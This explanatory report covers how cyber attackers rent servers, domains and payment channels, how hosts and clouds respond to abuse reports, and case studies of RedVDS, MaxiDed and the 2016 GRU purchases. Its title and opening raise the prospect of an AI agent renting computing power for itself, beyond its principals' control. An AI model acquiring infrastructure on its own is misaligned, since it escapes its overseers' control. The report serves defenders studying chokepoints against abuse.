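# The infrastructure cyber attackers must buy, where providers cut them off, and whether the same controls would stop an AI agent

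## What does an attacker have to rent or register, and from whom?

Attack infrastructure is the set of computers, internet names and online accounts from which someone carries out a break-in or a fraud. Attackers own very little of it. Criminal gangs and state intelligence services rent servers by the month, register domain names by the year and open email accounts under invented names, mostly with companies whose other customers are ordinary businesses. Any of those companies can refuse a customer or cut one off later. Security researchers have long debated whether this does attackers lasting harm. A newer question is whether it would also stop an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step) from renting computing power for itself.

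The sellers matter because victims see nothing while attackers are acquiring infrastructure. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists eight things attackers acquire beforehand, from domain names and servers to malicious advertising. In its entry on rented servers, *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020), MITRE says the target cannot easily prevent the purchase because it happens outside the systems the target runs. The target can look for the server once it is in use, but only the seller can refuse to rent it out.

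### What the attacker buys

A server is a computer that stays online and answers requests from other machines. Attackers usually rent a virtual private server (VPS), a share of a physical machine that the customer hires by the month or hour and controls remotely as though it were a whole computer. *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, a study by Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin for the security company Trend Micro, describes very different uses for these machines. The most important to an attacker is the command-and-control server, which sends instructions to malicious software (malware) on victims' computers and collects what the malware steals. An attacker who loses this server may lose the stolen data too, and police who seize it may find clues to who rented it, so attackers put it behind a chain of other servers that pass the traffic along. They treat much of the rest as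 disposable, because a server that holds a fake login page or scans the internet for weak machines may finish its job before anyone complains.

Attackers get domain names from a registrar, a company that sells names to the public. The registry above the registrar runs a whole ending, such as .com or Denmark's .dk. Fraudsters want names that a hurried reader will mistake for a bank's or a supplier's. Malware that finds its controller by name instead of numerical address can still reach it after a move, because the owner only has to point the name at the new server. Criminals sell a service called fast flux that automates this by rapidly switching a name among a pool of addresses, so losing any one hardly matters. Kropotov and colleagues watched sellers of fast flux fill their pools by renting from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud.

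Proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs) relay a customer's traffic, so the destination website records the relay's address instead of the customer's. Many people buy them for privacy or to get around censorship, and the companies that sell them are often legitimate.

Attackers also need a supply of email addresses and phone numbers before buying anything else, because hosting companies, registrars and social networks usually ask for an email address at sign-up and sometimes for a phone number that can receive a code.

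Last, attackers need a way to pay. A bank card normally ties a purchase to someone a bank has identified, so attackers like cryptocurrency and prepaid cards. But TrendAI's overview, *Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting 101*, found sellers in the criminal market who took PayPal, Mastercard and Visa. The sums are often small. Some legitimate providers offer free trials, which attackers can use to get servers for little or nothing, according to AWS's *Acquire Infrastructure*, a copy of MITRE's general entry. Some groups avoid buying part of this infrastructure by working from other people's hacked machines.

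### Who sells it

Attackers use mainstream clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, for the same reason as other customers, and also because traffic from a well-known cloud looks trustworthy. An organisation that blocked all of that traffic would cut itself off from much of the internet. MITRE reports that Nimbus Manticore, a suspected Iranian group, ran its control servers under Azure domain names.

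Thousands of hosting companies are cheaper than the large cloud providers, and some have a reputation for asking new customers almost no questions. Many are resellers, which rent infrastructure from a larger company, called the upstream provider, and rent it out again under their own names. The upstream provider has a contract with the reseller and may not know who is using the machine. TrendAI found official resellers of ordinary hosting companies advertising on criminal forums, in some cases without the hosting company's knowledge.

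RedVDS was a reseller that had sold remote Windows servers since 2019, for as little as $24 a month by Microsoft's account, until Microsoft and several police forces disrupted it in January 2026. According to Microsoft's investigators, it owned no data centre and rented from at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. When a customer paid in cryptocurrency, an automated process copied one master Windows installation onto a rented machine, and the server was ready within minutes. RedVDS set no limits on use and, according to its terms of service, kept no activity logs. The investigators linked more than 7,300 internet addresses to it, which hosted more than 3,700 lookalike domains within 30 days. Victims in the United States reported about $40 million in related fraud losses from March 2025 onwards. Microsoft had its own interest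 in the case, since RedVDS ran on unlicensed copies of Windows, but it also published how it recognised the servers. They all had the same computer name, which a normal cloud would have randomised.

*Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from five other countries, defines bulletproof hosts as providers that knowingly market and lease infrastructure to cybercriminals. These hosts do not cooperate in good faith with court orders or complaints, and some overwhelm complainants with paperwork. The guide also reports that they increasingly resell machines they have stolen or leased from legitimate companies. A legitimate data centre can therefore own a server that a small firm leases and a bulletproof host resells, while the attacker knows only the host's brand name.

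Not every criminal needs that protection. Kropotov and colleagues found that criminals use ordinary commercial hosts when local law permits the content or when the job will be over before the host has dealt with the complaints. Their example of the second case is phishing, which uses fake messages and login pages to steal passwords.

How much a seller knows about a buyer depends on its know-your-customer (KYC) check, the steps it takes to verify a customer's identity. CISA and its partners recommend that internet providers collect proof of identity, company records and bank details, which a provider can test with a one-cent payment. They also recommend that the customer send a code to the provider as well as receive one, because bulletproof operators cycle through phone numbers and mailboxes that cannot send messages. In *Executive Order 13984*, Trump (2021) told the Commerce Department to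 propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify foreign customers. The companies would have kept records of customers' names, national identification numbers, means of payment (including cryptocurrency wallets), and the internet addresses they logged in from.

### Why governments rent as well

A state intelligence service could afford its own data centres, but an attack from them would point to the government. Rented servers avoid this because anyone might have rented them. They also let an attacker connect from close to the target, since many organisations treat connections from distant countries with suspicion.

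MITRE's examples include Hafnium, a Chinese state group that operated from leased virtual private servers (VPSs) in the United States. Gamaredon, a Russian state group, used hosting companies outside Russia, and Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, rented VPSs to control its intrusions. For one North Korean campaign, Contagious Interview, MITRE names six sellers, including Stark Industries Solutions, RouterHosting and Leaseweb Singapore. MITRE also lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder ran the operation and moved data out through a VPS. MITRE compiles these cases from published investigations, so they show that renting infrastructure is widespread but not what share of state hacking depends on it.

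Attackers also rent servers because they can replace them in a few minutes, faster than investigators can go through a court. Trump justified his order by saying that foreign hackers move to replacement servers, and destroy the evidence on the old ones, before US officials can get information through legal process.

### What Russian military intelligence bought in 2016

On 13 July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking that targeted the 2016 presidential election. The indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), itemises purchases. Its contents are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*.

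According to prosecutors, the officers broke into the networks of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the party's committee for congressional races, and later published stolen documents through a website called DCLeaks. These are the main purchases the indictment describes.

| Purchase | Where, or from whom | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server that the officers called the "AMS panel" | Arizona | Collected keystrokes and screenshots from X-Agent, the malware on the victims' computers |
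| Leased computer | Illinois | Received documents that a second program, X-Tunnel, carried out of the networks |
| Server | Malaysia | Hosted the DCLeaks website |
| Three servers | A US company | One to run X-Tunnel, two to break into the DNC's cloud systems |
| DCLeaks domain name | A Romanian company, through a US payment processor | Address of the leak site |
| Domain name "linuxkrnl", ending in .net | Seller not named | Contact point written into a version of X-Agent |
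| VPN account | Seller not named | Logging in to the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0", an invented lone hacker |

The Illinois computer may be one of the three servers from the US company, but prosecutors did not say. The officers also used an overseas "middle server" to hide the link between the malware and Arizona, though it is not clear whether they rented it. Other domains imitated Google's login pages, with "qooqle" or "gooogle" in place of the real name. In September 2016 the officers opened accounts with the DNC's own cloud provider. They used the provider's tools to make backup copies of the DNC systems hosted there, then moved the copies into their own accounts.

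To pay for all of this, they laundered the equivalent of more than $95,000. They paid mainly in bitcoin. They earned some of it by mining, which means lending computing power to the bitcoin network, and got the rest through person-to-person exchanges, other digital currencies and prepaid cards. One email account, used largely to handle the bills, received hundreds of payment requests from about 100 other addresses. The officers used hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase, and gave false names and addresses. They bought the DCLeaks domain as "Carrie Feehan" of New York, and gave some vendors addresses such as "usa Denver AZ" or "gfhgh ghtbgfh fdgfdg WA".

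Several businesses could have refused the customer: the hosting companies in the United States and Malaysia, the Romanian company, the service that hid the domain buyer's identity, the VPN seller, the cloud provider and the US firms that processed many of the bitcoin payments. Prosecutors named none of them and accused none of knowing who the customer was. Anyone who read the gibberish address at checkout had a reason to stop the sale, and a registrar that screened for imitations of famous brands would have caught "gooogle". A company leasing a server to someone with a plausible name had no such warning.

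The payments made the pattern easier to see. The same pool of mined bitcoin paid for the DCLeaks domain, the renewal of the linuxkrnl domain and servers for the phishing operation. The bitcoin address used to buy the VPN account in March 2016 also funded the Malaysian server in April. Each seller saw one small order from a new email address, but a payment processor that handled several of the orders, or an investigator with the public bitcoin ledger, could have connected them.

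### Three tests of a chokepoint

Many attackers use the same few suppliers, but closing those suppliers may not stop them. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviewed cases in which earlier researchers had treated such clusters as the place to act, and urged more caution. Criminals often cluster because it is efficient, and those using the cheapest supplier may simply move when it closes. The number of suppliers that would accept attackers therefore matters more than the number they use now.

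A chokepoint, in the sense that matters for intervention, is a purchase that an attacker depends on and that meets three tests:

- Few sellers offer it, counting those that would accept the attacker if the present one refused.
- Switching is costly, in money or in time. The time includes whatever the attacker loses while the old service is down.
- Somebody can make the seller care, through the law, through an upstream provider's contract, or through a blocklist, a published list of addresses or domains that other networks refuse to deal with.

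A purchase that fails one test can still be worth refusing, but the refusal will mostly cost the attacker some inconvenience.

Closing email accounts does little to stop an attacker, since the GRU officers opened hundreds of them. Suspending domain names looks nearly as ineffective. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who has studied the spam business, told Scientific American that spammers can choose among thousands of registrars and get a new name within hours. The linuxkrnl domain was harder to replace because a copy of X-Agent with that name written into it stayed on the DNC's network until October 2016, about four months after a security company had begun to expel the intruders. If the registrar or registry had suspended the name, that copy would have lost its controller, unless it had a second contact point that prosecutors did not mention. A domain that is easy to replace on the day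 it is registered can therefore become hard to replace within months, once installed malware depends on it.

Servers are similar. The officers set up their middle server on or about 19 April 2016 and had the malware reporting to it by the next day, so a planned move took about a day. The move worked because they still controlled the malware and could direct it to the new server. A host that shut down a control server without warning would have disrupted the operation more, and at least the American hosts were within reach of American courts, but the hosts would first have needed a reason to suspect this customer.

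Payment does best on the third test, because many of the bitcoin payments passed through processors in the United States. It probably also does better than hosting on the first, although the indictment doesn't give the number of processors. It looks doubtful on the second, because the officers already had prepaid cards and dealt in several currencies, including US dollars. A processor that refused their bitcoin might only have sent them to another way of paying.

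## What happens when a hosting company learns that a customer is an attacker?

A hosting company usually learns about an attacker from somebody else, because the customer runs the rented machine and the company has little reason to look inside it. The company receives an abuse report, a complaint that a machine at a particular internet address has sent spam, hosted a fake login page or tried to break into another system. The report may come from a victim, a security firm, a police force or a hotline for reporting images of child abuse, but often a program sends it automatically. For example, Fail2Ban, a tool that protects servers from password guessing, can email the owner of an address after a set number of failed logins.

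### How a host handles a complaint

The report goes to the host's abuse desk, the staff or system that receives complaints about customers and decides what to do. It may go unread there. In July 2026 network operators discussed this problem on a mailing list of RIPE, their European forum, in the thread *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored* (2026). Web forms are replacing the mailboxes, and jordipalet (2026) objected that every host's form is different, so anyone who reports to many hosts has to build a separate tool for each. Serge Droz, another participant, wanted penalties for hosts that don't act, including large clouds, though he granted that those have a problem of scale.

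A host that reads an abuse report can ignore it, notify the customer and wait, help the customer fix the problem, suspend the server, or close the customer's account, according to *Tickets to Hide*, a 2026 study of one host's complaint records by Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg.

The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body, publishes guidance for hosts. M3AAWG (2015) advises a host to confirm that a complaint is valid, tell the customer about it, cite the contract terms or regulations at issue, allow time to fix the problem and check that the fix worked. If the customer does not respond, the host should suspend the account. If the abuse continues and the customer still does not respond, the host should terminate it. Before terminating, the host should consider how long the customer has been with it, the size of the account, and the number and type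 of offences. The customer then gets a set period to retrieve data.

This procedure suits a business whose website has been hacked. M3AAWG attributes most phishing pages to compromised accounts, almost always ones running outdated software. But a customer who rented the server to steal passwords, and learns that someone has complained, can copy the passwords elsewhere and leave. M3AAWG therefore makes an exception for fraudulent accounts, saying the host should not let their owners retrieve data and should take care not to alert them. So the host has to work out whether the customer is an attacker or a victim, and a report that gives only an internet address isn't enough to tell. This is even harder when the customer is a reseller.

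M3AAWG also ranks complaints by urgency. Complaints about child exploitation are critical. High-priority complaints concern servers that control botnets (networks of hacked computers under one operator) and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. Malware, phishing and password guessing are medium priority, spam is low, and port scanning (probing other people's machines for open services) is very low. Copyright complaints rank high or medium in North America, where US law protects hosts that respond to them, and may rank lower in Europe. Hosts can depart from this order. For example, M3AAWG says a massive spam campaign may deserve attention before the control server of a dormant botnet.

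The guidance suggests handling complaints faster when they come from reliable reporters, such as the operators of widely used blocklists. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains a similar rule. National regulators award "trusted flagger" status to organisations with expertise in detecting illegal content, and online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must give those organisations' reports priority. The duty does not cover every company that rents out servers. Bijmans and colleagues also question appointing flaggers country by country. They see no need for 27 sets of national flaggers to repeat the work of Spamhaus, a blocklist publisher, because spam and malware, unlike copyright law, do not differ between member states.

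### Nine years of complaints at one Dutch host

When a phishing page stays up after a complaint, outsiders can't tell whether the host ignored the complaint or the customer ignored the host. In September 2020 the Dutch Fiscal Information and Investigation Service raided a hosting company and copied its records, and Bijmans and colleagues at Delft University of Technology got access to part of them. The company, which they do not name, had operated since the early 2000s with its own data centre in the Netherlands, and it changed brands twice during the period they studied. Police and security researchers called it bulletproof, and it had appeared on lists of the worst hosts for about a decade, but it was still in business in 2025.

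The researchers extracted 1,309,540 abuse reports, dated from August 2011 to September 2020, from the customer-service database and two abuse mailboxes. They sorted the reports into M3AAWG's categories by keyword, then checked 100 by hand and agreed with the sorting in 95. They identified the customer who held the internet address in each report at the time, and matched the company's notices to reports about the same address from the previous two weeks. In doubtful cases they assumed that the company had acted, and they counted 3,120 notices as responses although no matching report survived. Even so, they could link only 2.6% of the reports to a notice.

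| Type of complaint | Industry priority | Reports | Linked to a notice | Median time to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse and harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Botnet control and DDoS | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing, password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
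| Copyright and trademarks | Varies by country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |

(The text of the study gives 11.7% for botnet control and DDoS, but its counts work out at 11.1%.)

Copyright reports lower the overall response rate, which is 9.7% without them. The percentages also count reports, not customers, which may make the company look worse in some categories than it was. One automated system sent the same DDoS complaint every 15 seconds, and a single customer attracted 29,623 scanning reports in two years. No abuse desk would answer each of those separately. But repetition can't explain why spam, a low priority in the industry's ranking, got more than twice the response rate of malware and phishing.

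The company's response depended much more on who sent the report. It notified the customer after 84% of Spamhaus's reports of botnet control servers, 83% of its listings for scanning and comment spam, and 60% of its spam reports. The rate was 72% for reports from Netcraft, a company that gets phishing sites taken down, and 54% for those from its competitor PhishLabs. Reports from Fail2Ban, which made up at least 39% of the malware, phishing and password-guessing complaints, rarely led to anything. One of the two abuse mailboxes held 55,979 emails, and 29,686 of them were in a folder named "Ignore".

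Spamhaus got results because it could hurt the whole company. It first lists the offending address and tells the owner of the address range. If the spam continues, it can list the surrounding block of addresses, and eventually the host's entire network, so that other customers have their email refused. This happened to the company more than once. On Christmas Day 2011 an employee wrote to one customer, "Spamhaus listed your IPs, and we didn't care," but added that Spamhaus had now listed every address the company had and thousands of people could not send email. Level 3, a network operator that exchanged traffic with the company, forwarded complaints that led to 93 notices. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that the company feared losing its connection to Level 3.

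DDoS attacks threatened the company more directly because heavy outgoing traffic could damage its own network. The company therefore watched for such traffic itself, and it slowed one customer's connection during an attack. DDoS was also the only category in which the researchers found any terminations. The company terminated four customers, although 3,114 had been reported at least once.

A single complaint posed no threat to the firm, but acting on it took staff time and risked losing a paying customer. Fewer than five people at the firm wrote to customers. They told customers that they passed complaints on only because the authorities required it, and that they did not want to play judge. In the RIPE thread, Suresh Ramasubramanian wrote that lax hosts still act quite fast against customers who use stolen cards. The same calculation may explain this, since the host presumably bears the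 loss. Criminals who expect a host to leave them alone for a long time may therefore pay honestly. Those who expect to be thrown out usually choose cheap servers with automated sign-up and pay with stolen cards or hijacked PayPal accounts, according to Spamhaus' *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012).

Another explanation for the response rates is that the company acted on good evidence. Netcraft and PhishLabs had no blocklist to punish it with, but they check each phishing page before reporting it and supply details, and Netcraft goes back to see whether the page has gone. That probably accounts for part of their success. The copyright complaints are a better test, because professional reporters sent most of them and the results still differed enormously. NetResult, a takedown firm, sent 126,085 reports over the years, and the company responded with four notices. BREIN,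 the Dutch copyright watchdog, could take the company to court. When BREIN complained, the company gave customers 12 to 24 hours to fix the problem, because it felt it could not "afford problems with these people". The study was observational, so it can't measure how much each cause contributed, but expertise alone clearly was not enough.

Reports of child sexual abuse material support the same conclusion. The company acted on 16% of reports from the British hotline and 24% from the Dutch one, though both specialise in this material. The yearly rate for all reports of this kind then rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, when the Dutch Justice Department was putting pressure on bad hosts and the company had opened a website for takedown requests. Of the reports filed through that website, 94% led to a swift notice. If the hotlines' experience is typical, trusted flagger status will achieve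 little at a host like this one unless it comes with a penalty for inaction, or at least a convenient reporting channel.

### What a notice was worth

These rates measure whether the company told the customer, not whether it removed an attacker. When Spamhaus reported a botnet control server, the customer had six hours before automatic suspension. In other cases the company protected itself and kept the customer. It offered to route blocklisted customers' email through addresses that Spamhaus had not listed. After repeated complaints from the English Premier League, it asked a customer who ran illegal sports streams for permission to move the server to a "more offshore" address. It had to reconsider this practice after the league took legal action in 2018.

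Resellers were particularly successful at keeping their accounts. One, which sold offshore virtual servers, accumulated more than 18,000 malware, phishing and password-guessing reports and never lost its account. In December 2014 the hosting company told another reseller, with 3,764 such reports, that it was selling bulletproof hosting and had to leave, and took its servers offline. The reseller replied that nobody had sent it the reports and that it wanted to settle the matter. After some back-and-forth, business continued as before.

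A threat to the host can produce a quick response without doing the attacker much harm. The attacker loses most when the host has no easier fix than removing the customer. A DDoS attack harms the network for as long as the customer is on it, and changing the customer's IP address doesn't help. Hosts could more easily work around a Spamhaus listing of a single spamming address, at least until Spamhaus widened the listing.

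These records come from one company with an exceptionally bad reputation, and Bijmans and colleagues decline to extend its numbers to the industry. The records stop in 2020, before the Digital Services Act. The researchers also suspect that someone deleted emails from the abuse mailboxes, which would make the true response rate even lower. Earlier studies they cite found that a substantial share of hosts remove abusive material after a notice, so an ordinary host may well act on the kind of complaint from a stranger that this one ignored. The order of the pressures seems more likely to apply to other hosts than the percentages, since they also depend on working email and network connections.

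Outsiders also can't easily pick out the hosts that need pressure. Researchers have proposed spotting malicious networks by how they announce their internet addresses, for instance by how many announcements are short-lived. Bijmans and colleagues compared the company with three other bad hosts and three reputable Dutch ones. Short-lived announcements were more common at the reputable hosts, where 47% to 81% lasted less than half a year, compared with 43% at the company. Only the yearly pattern set the bad hosts apart. They added and dropped large parts of their address space each year, possibly to escape blocklists, while the reputable hosts rarely dropped much.

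### Clouds that look for attackers themselves

The largest cloud companies can act against attackers without waiting for complaints. Amazon and Microsoft employ investigators who track particular groups of attackers, and both have published accounts of operations they began on their own initiative.

In August 2025, Amazon discovered a new campaign by APT29, a group that US officials attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, a different agency from the GRU. According to The Record's *Amazon shuts down watering hole attack attributed to Russia's APT29 hacking group*, Amazon's investigators found it using a detection method they had written for servers and domains typical of the group. The attackers had broken into legitimate websites and added code that redirected visitors to a fake version of the security check that many people have seen from Cloudflare, an internet company. The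 code redirected only about one visitor in ten, which made it harder to notice. The fake page led into a Microsoft sign-in procedure meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, in which the user approves a device by entering a code. Victims who entered the code approved a device that belonged to the attackers.

AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia's APT29* describes how Amazon isolated the rented Amazon servers that APT29 was using, worked with Cloudflare and others to disrupt the group's domains, and shared information with Microsoft. The group then moved to another cloud provider and registered new domains, again with "cloudflare" in the name. It also moved the redirection from code in the visitor's browser to the server, where it is harder for outsiders to inspect. Amazon calls the adaptation rapid but does not say how many hours or days it took. Amazon continued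 to track the group after the move, but needed other companies to act because the servers were no longer its own.

In October 2024 Amazon had already disrupted an APT29 campaign that used domains imitating its cloud service, AWS. Ten months later the group returned with a different trick, using servers rented from Amazon. AWS does not report how many servers it isolated or how many people the attackers had fooled, so it is unclear how much this set the group back. Isolating the servers evidently interrupted the campaign but did not stop it.

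Microsoft, which disrupted the reseller RedVDS in January 2026, saw the attacks as the email provider of many victims, not as the host. In one month, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 2,600 RedVDS machines that together sent its customers an average of one million phishing messages a day. That is fewer than 400 a day per machine, which would hardly stand out in a data centre. Complaints about individual IP addresses would not have worked well either, because RedVDS customers could wipe a server and reinstall it with a new address within minutes. By the time a host read a complaint, the attacker might already have given up the address it named.

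Victims also found out late. H2-Pharma, an Alabama drug company, paid more than $7.3 million to fraudsters who used a domain one letter different from its German supplier's. It learned of the fraud on 20 May 2025, weeks after the first payment, when the real supplier asked why it had not received any money.

Microsoft's investigators bought RedVDS subscriptions under cover and traced the cryptocurrency payments. The operator's registered address in the Bahamas was a university building that no longer existed. Because RedVDS ran on pirated Windows, Microsoft could sue in a US court, which let it seize the two domains that hosted the shop and the customer portal. A second suit, in the United Kingdom, helped it get information about the operators and customers. German authorities seized a central server.

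That closed the shop, but the machines customers had already rented were still running at ordinary hosting companies. Microsoft sent those companies notices through a semi-automated system that relies on each country's law. Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* reports that 95% of RedVDS's virtual computers, presumably of those Microsoft had traced, were taken down in the first week after the lawsuit. Individual complainants at the Dutch host had much less success. Microsoft's notices came from a large company that was already in court, which gave the hosts a reason to act, and every RedVDS machine shared an identifying computer name, which left them little to investigate. As with Netcraft, the figure doesn't show how much of the result came from the pressure and how much from the evidence.

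The machines went offline quickly in that first week, but Microsoft links RedVDS to more than $66 million in confirmed losses since 2019. Microsoft measured how many machines went offline, but does not say how many customers had rented elsewhere by the end of the week. Alternatives were easy to find. In December 2025, a month before the takedown, Sophos' *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure* identified two other recurring Windows computer names, one shared by 3,645 machines open to remote login and the other by 7,937. Sophos had seen both names in criminal activity, though it warned against attributing all the machines to one attacker. Most of the machines were in Russia, where a notice backed by an American lawsuit would probably be less effective.

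## How does bulletproof hosting work, and does it pay?

Bijmans and colleagues found that the Dutch company that ignored most of its complaints did as little as possible to prevent abuse, but they found no sign in its records that it had meant to enable abuse from the start. Bulletproof hosts go further and sell their tolerance of abuse. They have changed how they do this more than once, usually after defenders learned to recognise the old method.

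### From private networks to rented servers

Early bulletproof hosts, such as the Russian Business Network and McColo, ran their own networks. They held their own internet addresses, so any report of abuse went to the host itself, which had promised its customers to ignore complaints. But filling a network with attackers also made it easy to find, because researchers could count how many of its addresses appeared on blocklists. Other operators could then refuse all its traffic, or disconnect from it, without harming many innocent customers.

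Many hosts responded by becoming resellers of legitimate companies' servers. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, tested how hard this was. Using a false name and address and a working phone number, they applied to two hosting companies, ColoCrossing and Voxility. One company checked the phone number by text message, and the other required a call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had a server in the United States with eight IP addresses for $79 a month and one in Europe with sixteen for $215.

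A reseller's attackers share a network with the upstream provider's ordinary customers, so scoring whole networks no longer works. Alrwais and colleagues took about 30,000 addresses that a commercial blocklist had named over three days in July 2016. Only 50 of them, or 0.17%, belonged to networks with a bad enough score to count as bulletproof. According to the public registry of internet addresses, 80.3% were sub-allocated, which means that they lay in a smaller block carved out of a provider's larger one. A client of the provider ran 43% of these sub-allocations. (Bijmans and colleagues, who cite the 80.3%, attribute the blocklist to Spamhaus and put the clients' share at half.)

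The 80.3% is weaker evidence of resale than it looks, because sub-allocation is normal. About 8.3 million of the roughly 9 million blocks in the daily copies of the registry were sub-allocated, so a random sample of innocent addresses might also have produced a high figure. The 0.17% is more useful because it means that a defender who blocked only the worst networks would have missed nearly everything on the list.

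Alrwais and colleagues therefore looked for bad blocks inside good networks. They trained a program on blocks that Spamhaus had linked to spammers and criminals, and on blocks from large, reputable hosts. The program used fourteen features, including how quickly domain names came and went and how much of the block was in use. In tests it caught 98% of the known bad blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were false positives. When they ran it on registry records from December 2015 to August 2016, it flagged about 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks.

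The method needed an average of 130 days of activity to flag a new block, but the blocks that data centres handed out and took back lasted an average of 121 days. It also depended on providers recording in the registry who had received each block. When the researchers tried it on 21 blocks containing addresses they had bought or tested from bulletproof sellers, it flagged only a third. Some of the others may have been used mostly for legitimate purposes, since one belonged to Amazon.

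### A marketplace for servers that allow abuse

MaxiDed, a company registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica, sold servers without appearing in those registry records because it had no network or addresses of its own. By 2018 it offered 2,921 servers on which it openly permitted abuse, while the largest of five competitors offered 55. Dutch and Thai police shut it down that May and seized its servers. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed the company's database, which covered more than seven years, in *Platforms in Everything*.

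MaxiDed worked as a marketplace for 14 outside merchants. A merchant looked for servers on the retail and auction sites of legitimate hosting companies, copied the offers into MaxiDed's shop at a higher price, and ticked which of twelve kinds of abuse the customer could commit. These ranged from sharing pirated files to scanning the internet and forging the source address of traffic, a technique used in DDoS attacks. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name. The merchant rented the server from the hosting company only after the customer had paid. MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale and the merchant received the rest.

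One of the researchers posed as a customer in the live chat and asked for servers to run malware, spam and a botnet. The operator sent links to suitable offers and explained that the company did not mention those uses on its public list of permitted uses.

Searching for bad blocks did not work against this arrangement, because most merchants appear to have bought servers as ordinary retail customers and received no block of their own. Noroozian and colleagues checked 220 of the servers, ten at each of 22 reputable upstream providers. The registry showed a sub-allocation for only 24% of them, and none of the records pointed to MaxiDed. Any abuse from the rest counted against the upstream provider, where it was a small part of the total.

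Blocklists did little better at identifying addresses. Of the lists the researchers checked, one from Spamhaus caught the most, and it included only 40 of the 906 addresses that MaxiDed's customers used in 2017. The same list included 696 of the 3,573 domains on those servers, so the attackers' domains were evidently easier to spot than their servers. These lists cover spam, phishing, malware and botnets, so they would not have caught customers who shared pirated films.

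### Who loses when a server goes down

If the upstream provider noticed the abuse and shut a server down, the customer bore the loss because MaxiDed gave no refunds. By then the merchant had received the money and MaxiDed had taken its fee. Customers limited the loss by choosing shorter leases for riskier work. The table groups the servers by the riskiest activity the merchant allowed.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Ended early by upstream provider | Median days lost |
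| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 15.7% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18.2% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs, dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23.0% | 28 |
| Link spam, gambling, illicit pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 19.6% | 13 |
| Scanning | $164 | 46 days | 15.4% | 3 |
| Forged source addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19.2% | 6 |

(The prices are for all servers on offer, including those that nobody bought.)

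In the riskiest group, the median customer paid $174 for a month. Providers ended leases early on roughly one server in five, and the median loss was then 6 days, or about $34. Takedowns therefore added about $7 to the cost of an average lease. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages, but even a cost several times higher would hardly deter someone planning a profitable attack.

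MaxiDed sometimes made money from takedowns. When one customer complained that a server had gone down after abuse reports, the operator asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to turn it back on. The company also charged for reinstalling a server or moving files to a new one.

The customers in the table lost rent, and nobody recorded what else they lost. An attacker who loses a control server can also lose stolen data, but if the server holds nothing unique, a single removal does little harm to the seller or the customer.

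The seller's permission for abuse did not protect servers much either. Upstream providers terminated 15.7% of the servers sold without it, only a few points below the rate for most of the groups that allowed abuse. One reason is that some customers broke the rules on the cheaper servers. MaxiDed's operators disapproved because they thought those customers should have bought the more expensive servers that allowed abuse.

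### Why no single supplier mattered much

MaxiDed's merchants used 394 upstream providers. Fifteen of these hosted half of the servers sold with permission for abuse, and 57 hosted 80%. The top fifteen were not much of a chokepoint, because hundreds of other providers would have remained if all fifteen had refused the merchants. The two merchants with the widest supply used 276 and 134 providers, and only five of the top fifteen were common to the two leading merchants.

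Supply also far exceeded demand. Merchants listed 14,931 different offers that permitted abuse over the seven years, and customers bought only about a fifth of them. A provider that withdrew its servers would mostly have reduced this surplus.

The merchants were more concentrated. Two of them supplied 89% of the offers that permitted abuse and made 70% of the sales. Noroozian and colleagues think removing those two would have disrupted the marketplace, but nobody outside it knew they existed. The two probably survived its closure because they could take their servers to another shop, though they may have lost money that MaxiDed owed them.

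### Did it make money?

On MaxiDed, the median price of a VPS was $35 a month if abuse was allowed and $25 if it wasn't. For a whole physical machine, the median prices were $146 and $95. Security researchers had generally assumed that bulletproof hosts charged high prices for their protection, but these mark-ups were 40% and 54%, and they had to cover both the merchant's margin and MaxiDed's fee. The merchants were also competing to sell nearly identical servers.

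MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years. It paid $1.59 million to merchants and $1.53 million to upstream providers for servers that it sold directly, nearly all of them without permission for abuse. That left about $280,000 before wages, offices and equipment. The researchers had no records of those costs. The best year was 2013, when $278,000 was left after payments to merchants and upstream providers. Revenue peaked at $733,000 in 2016, but only $7,000 was left after the same payments. The company lost $306,000 in 2017 and another $185,000 in 2018 before the police arrived.

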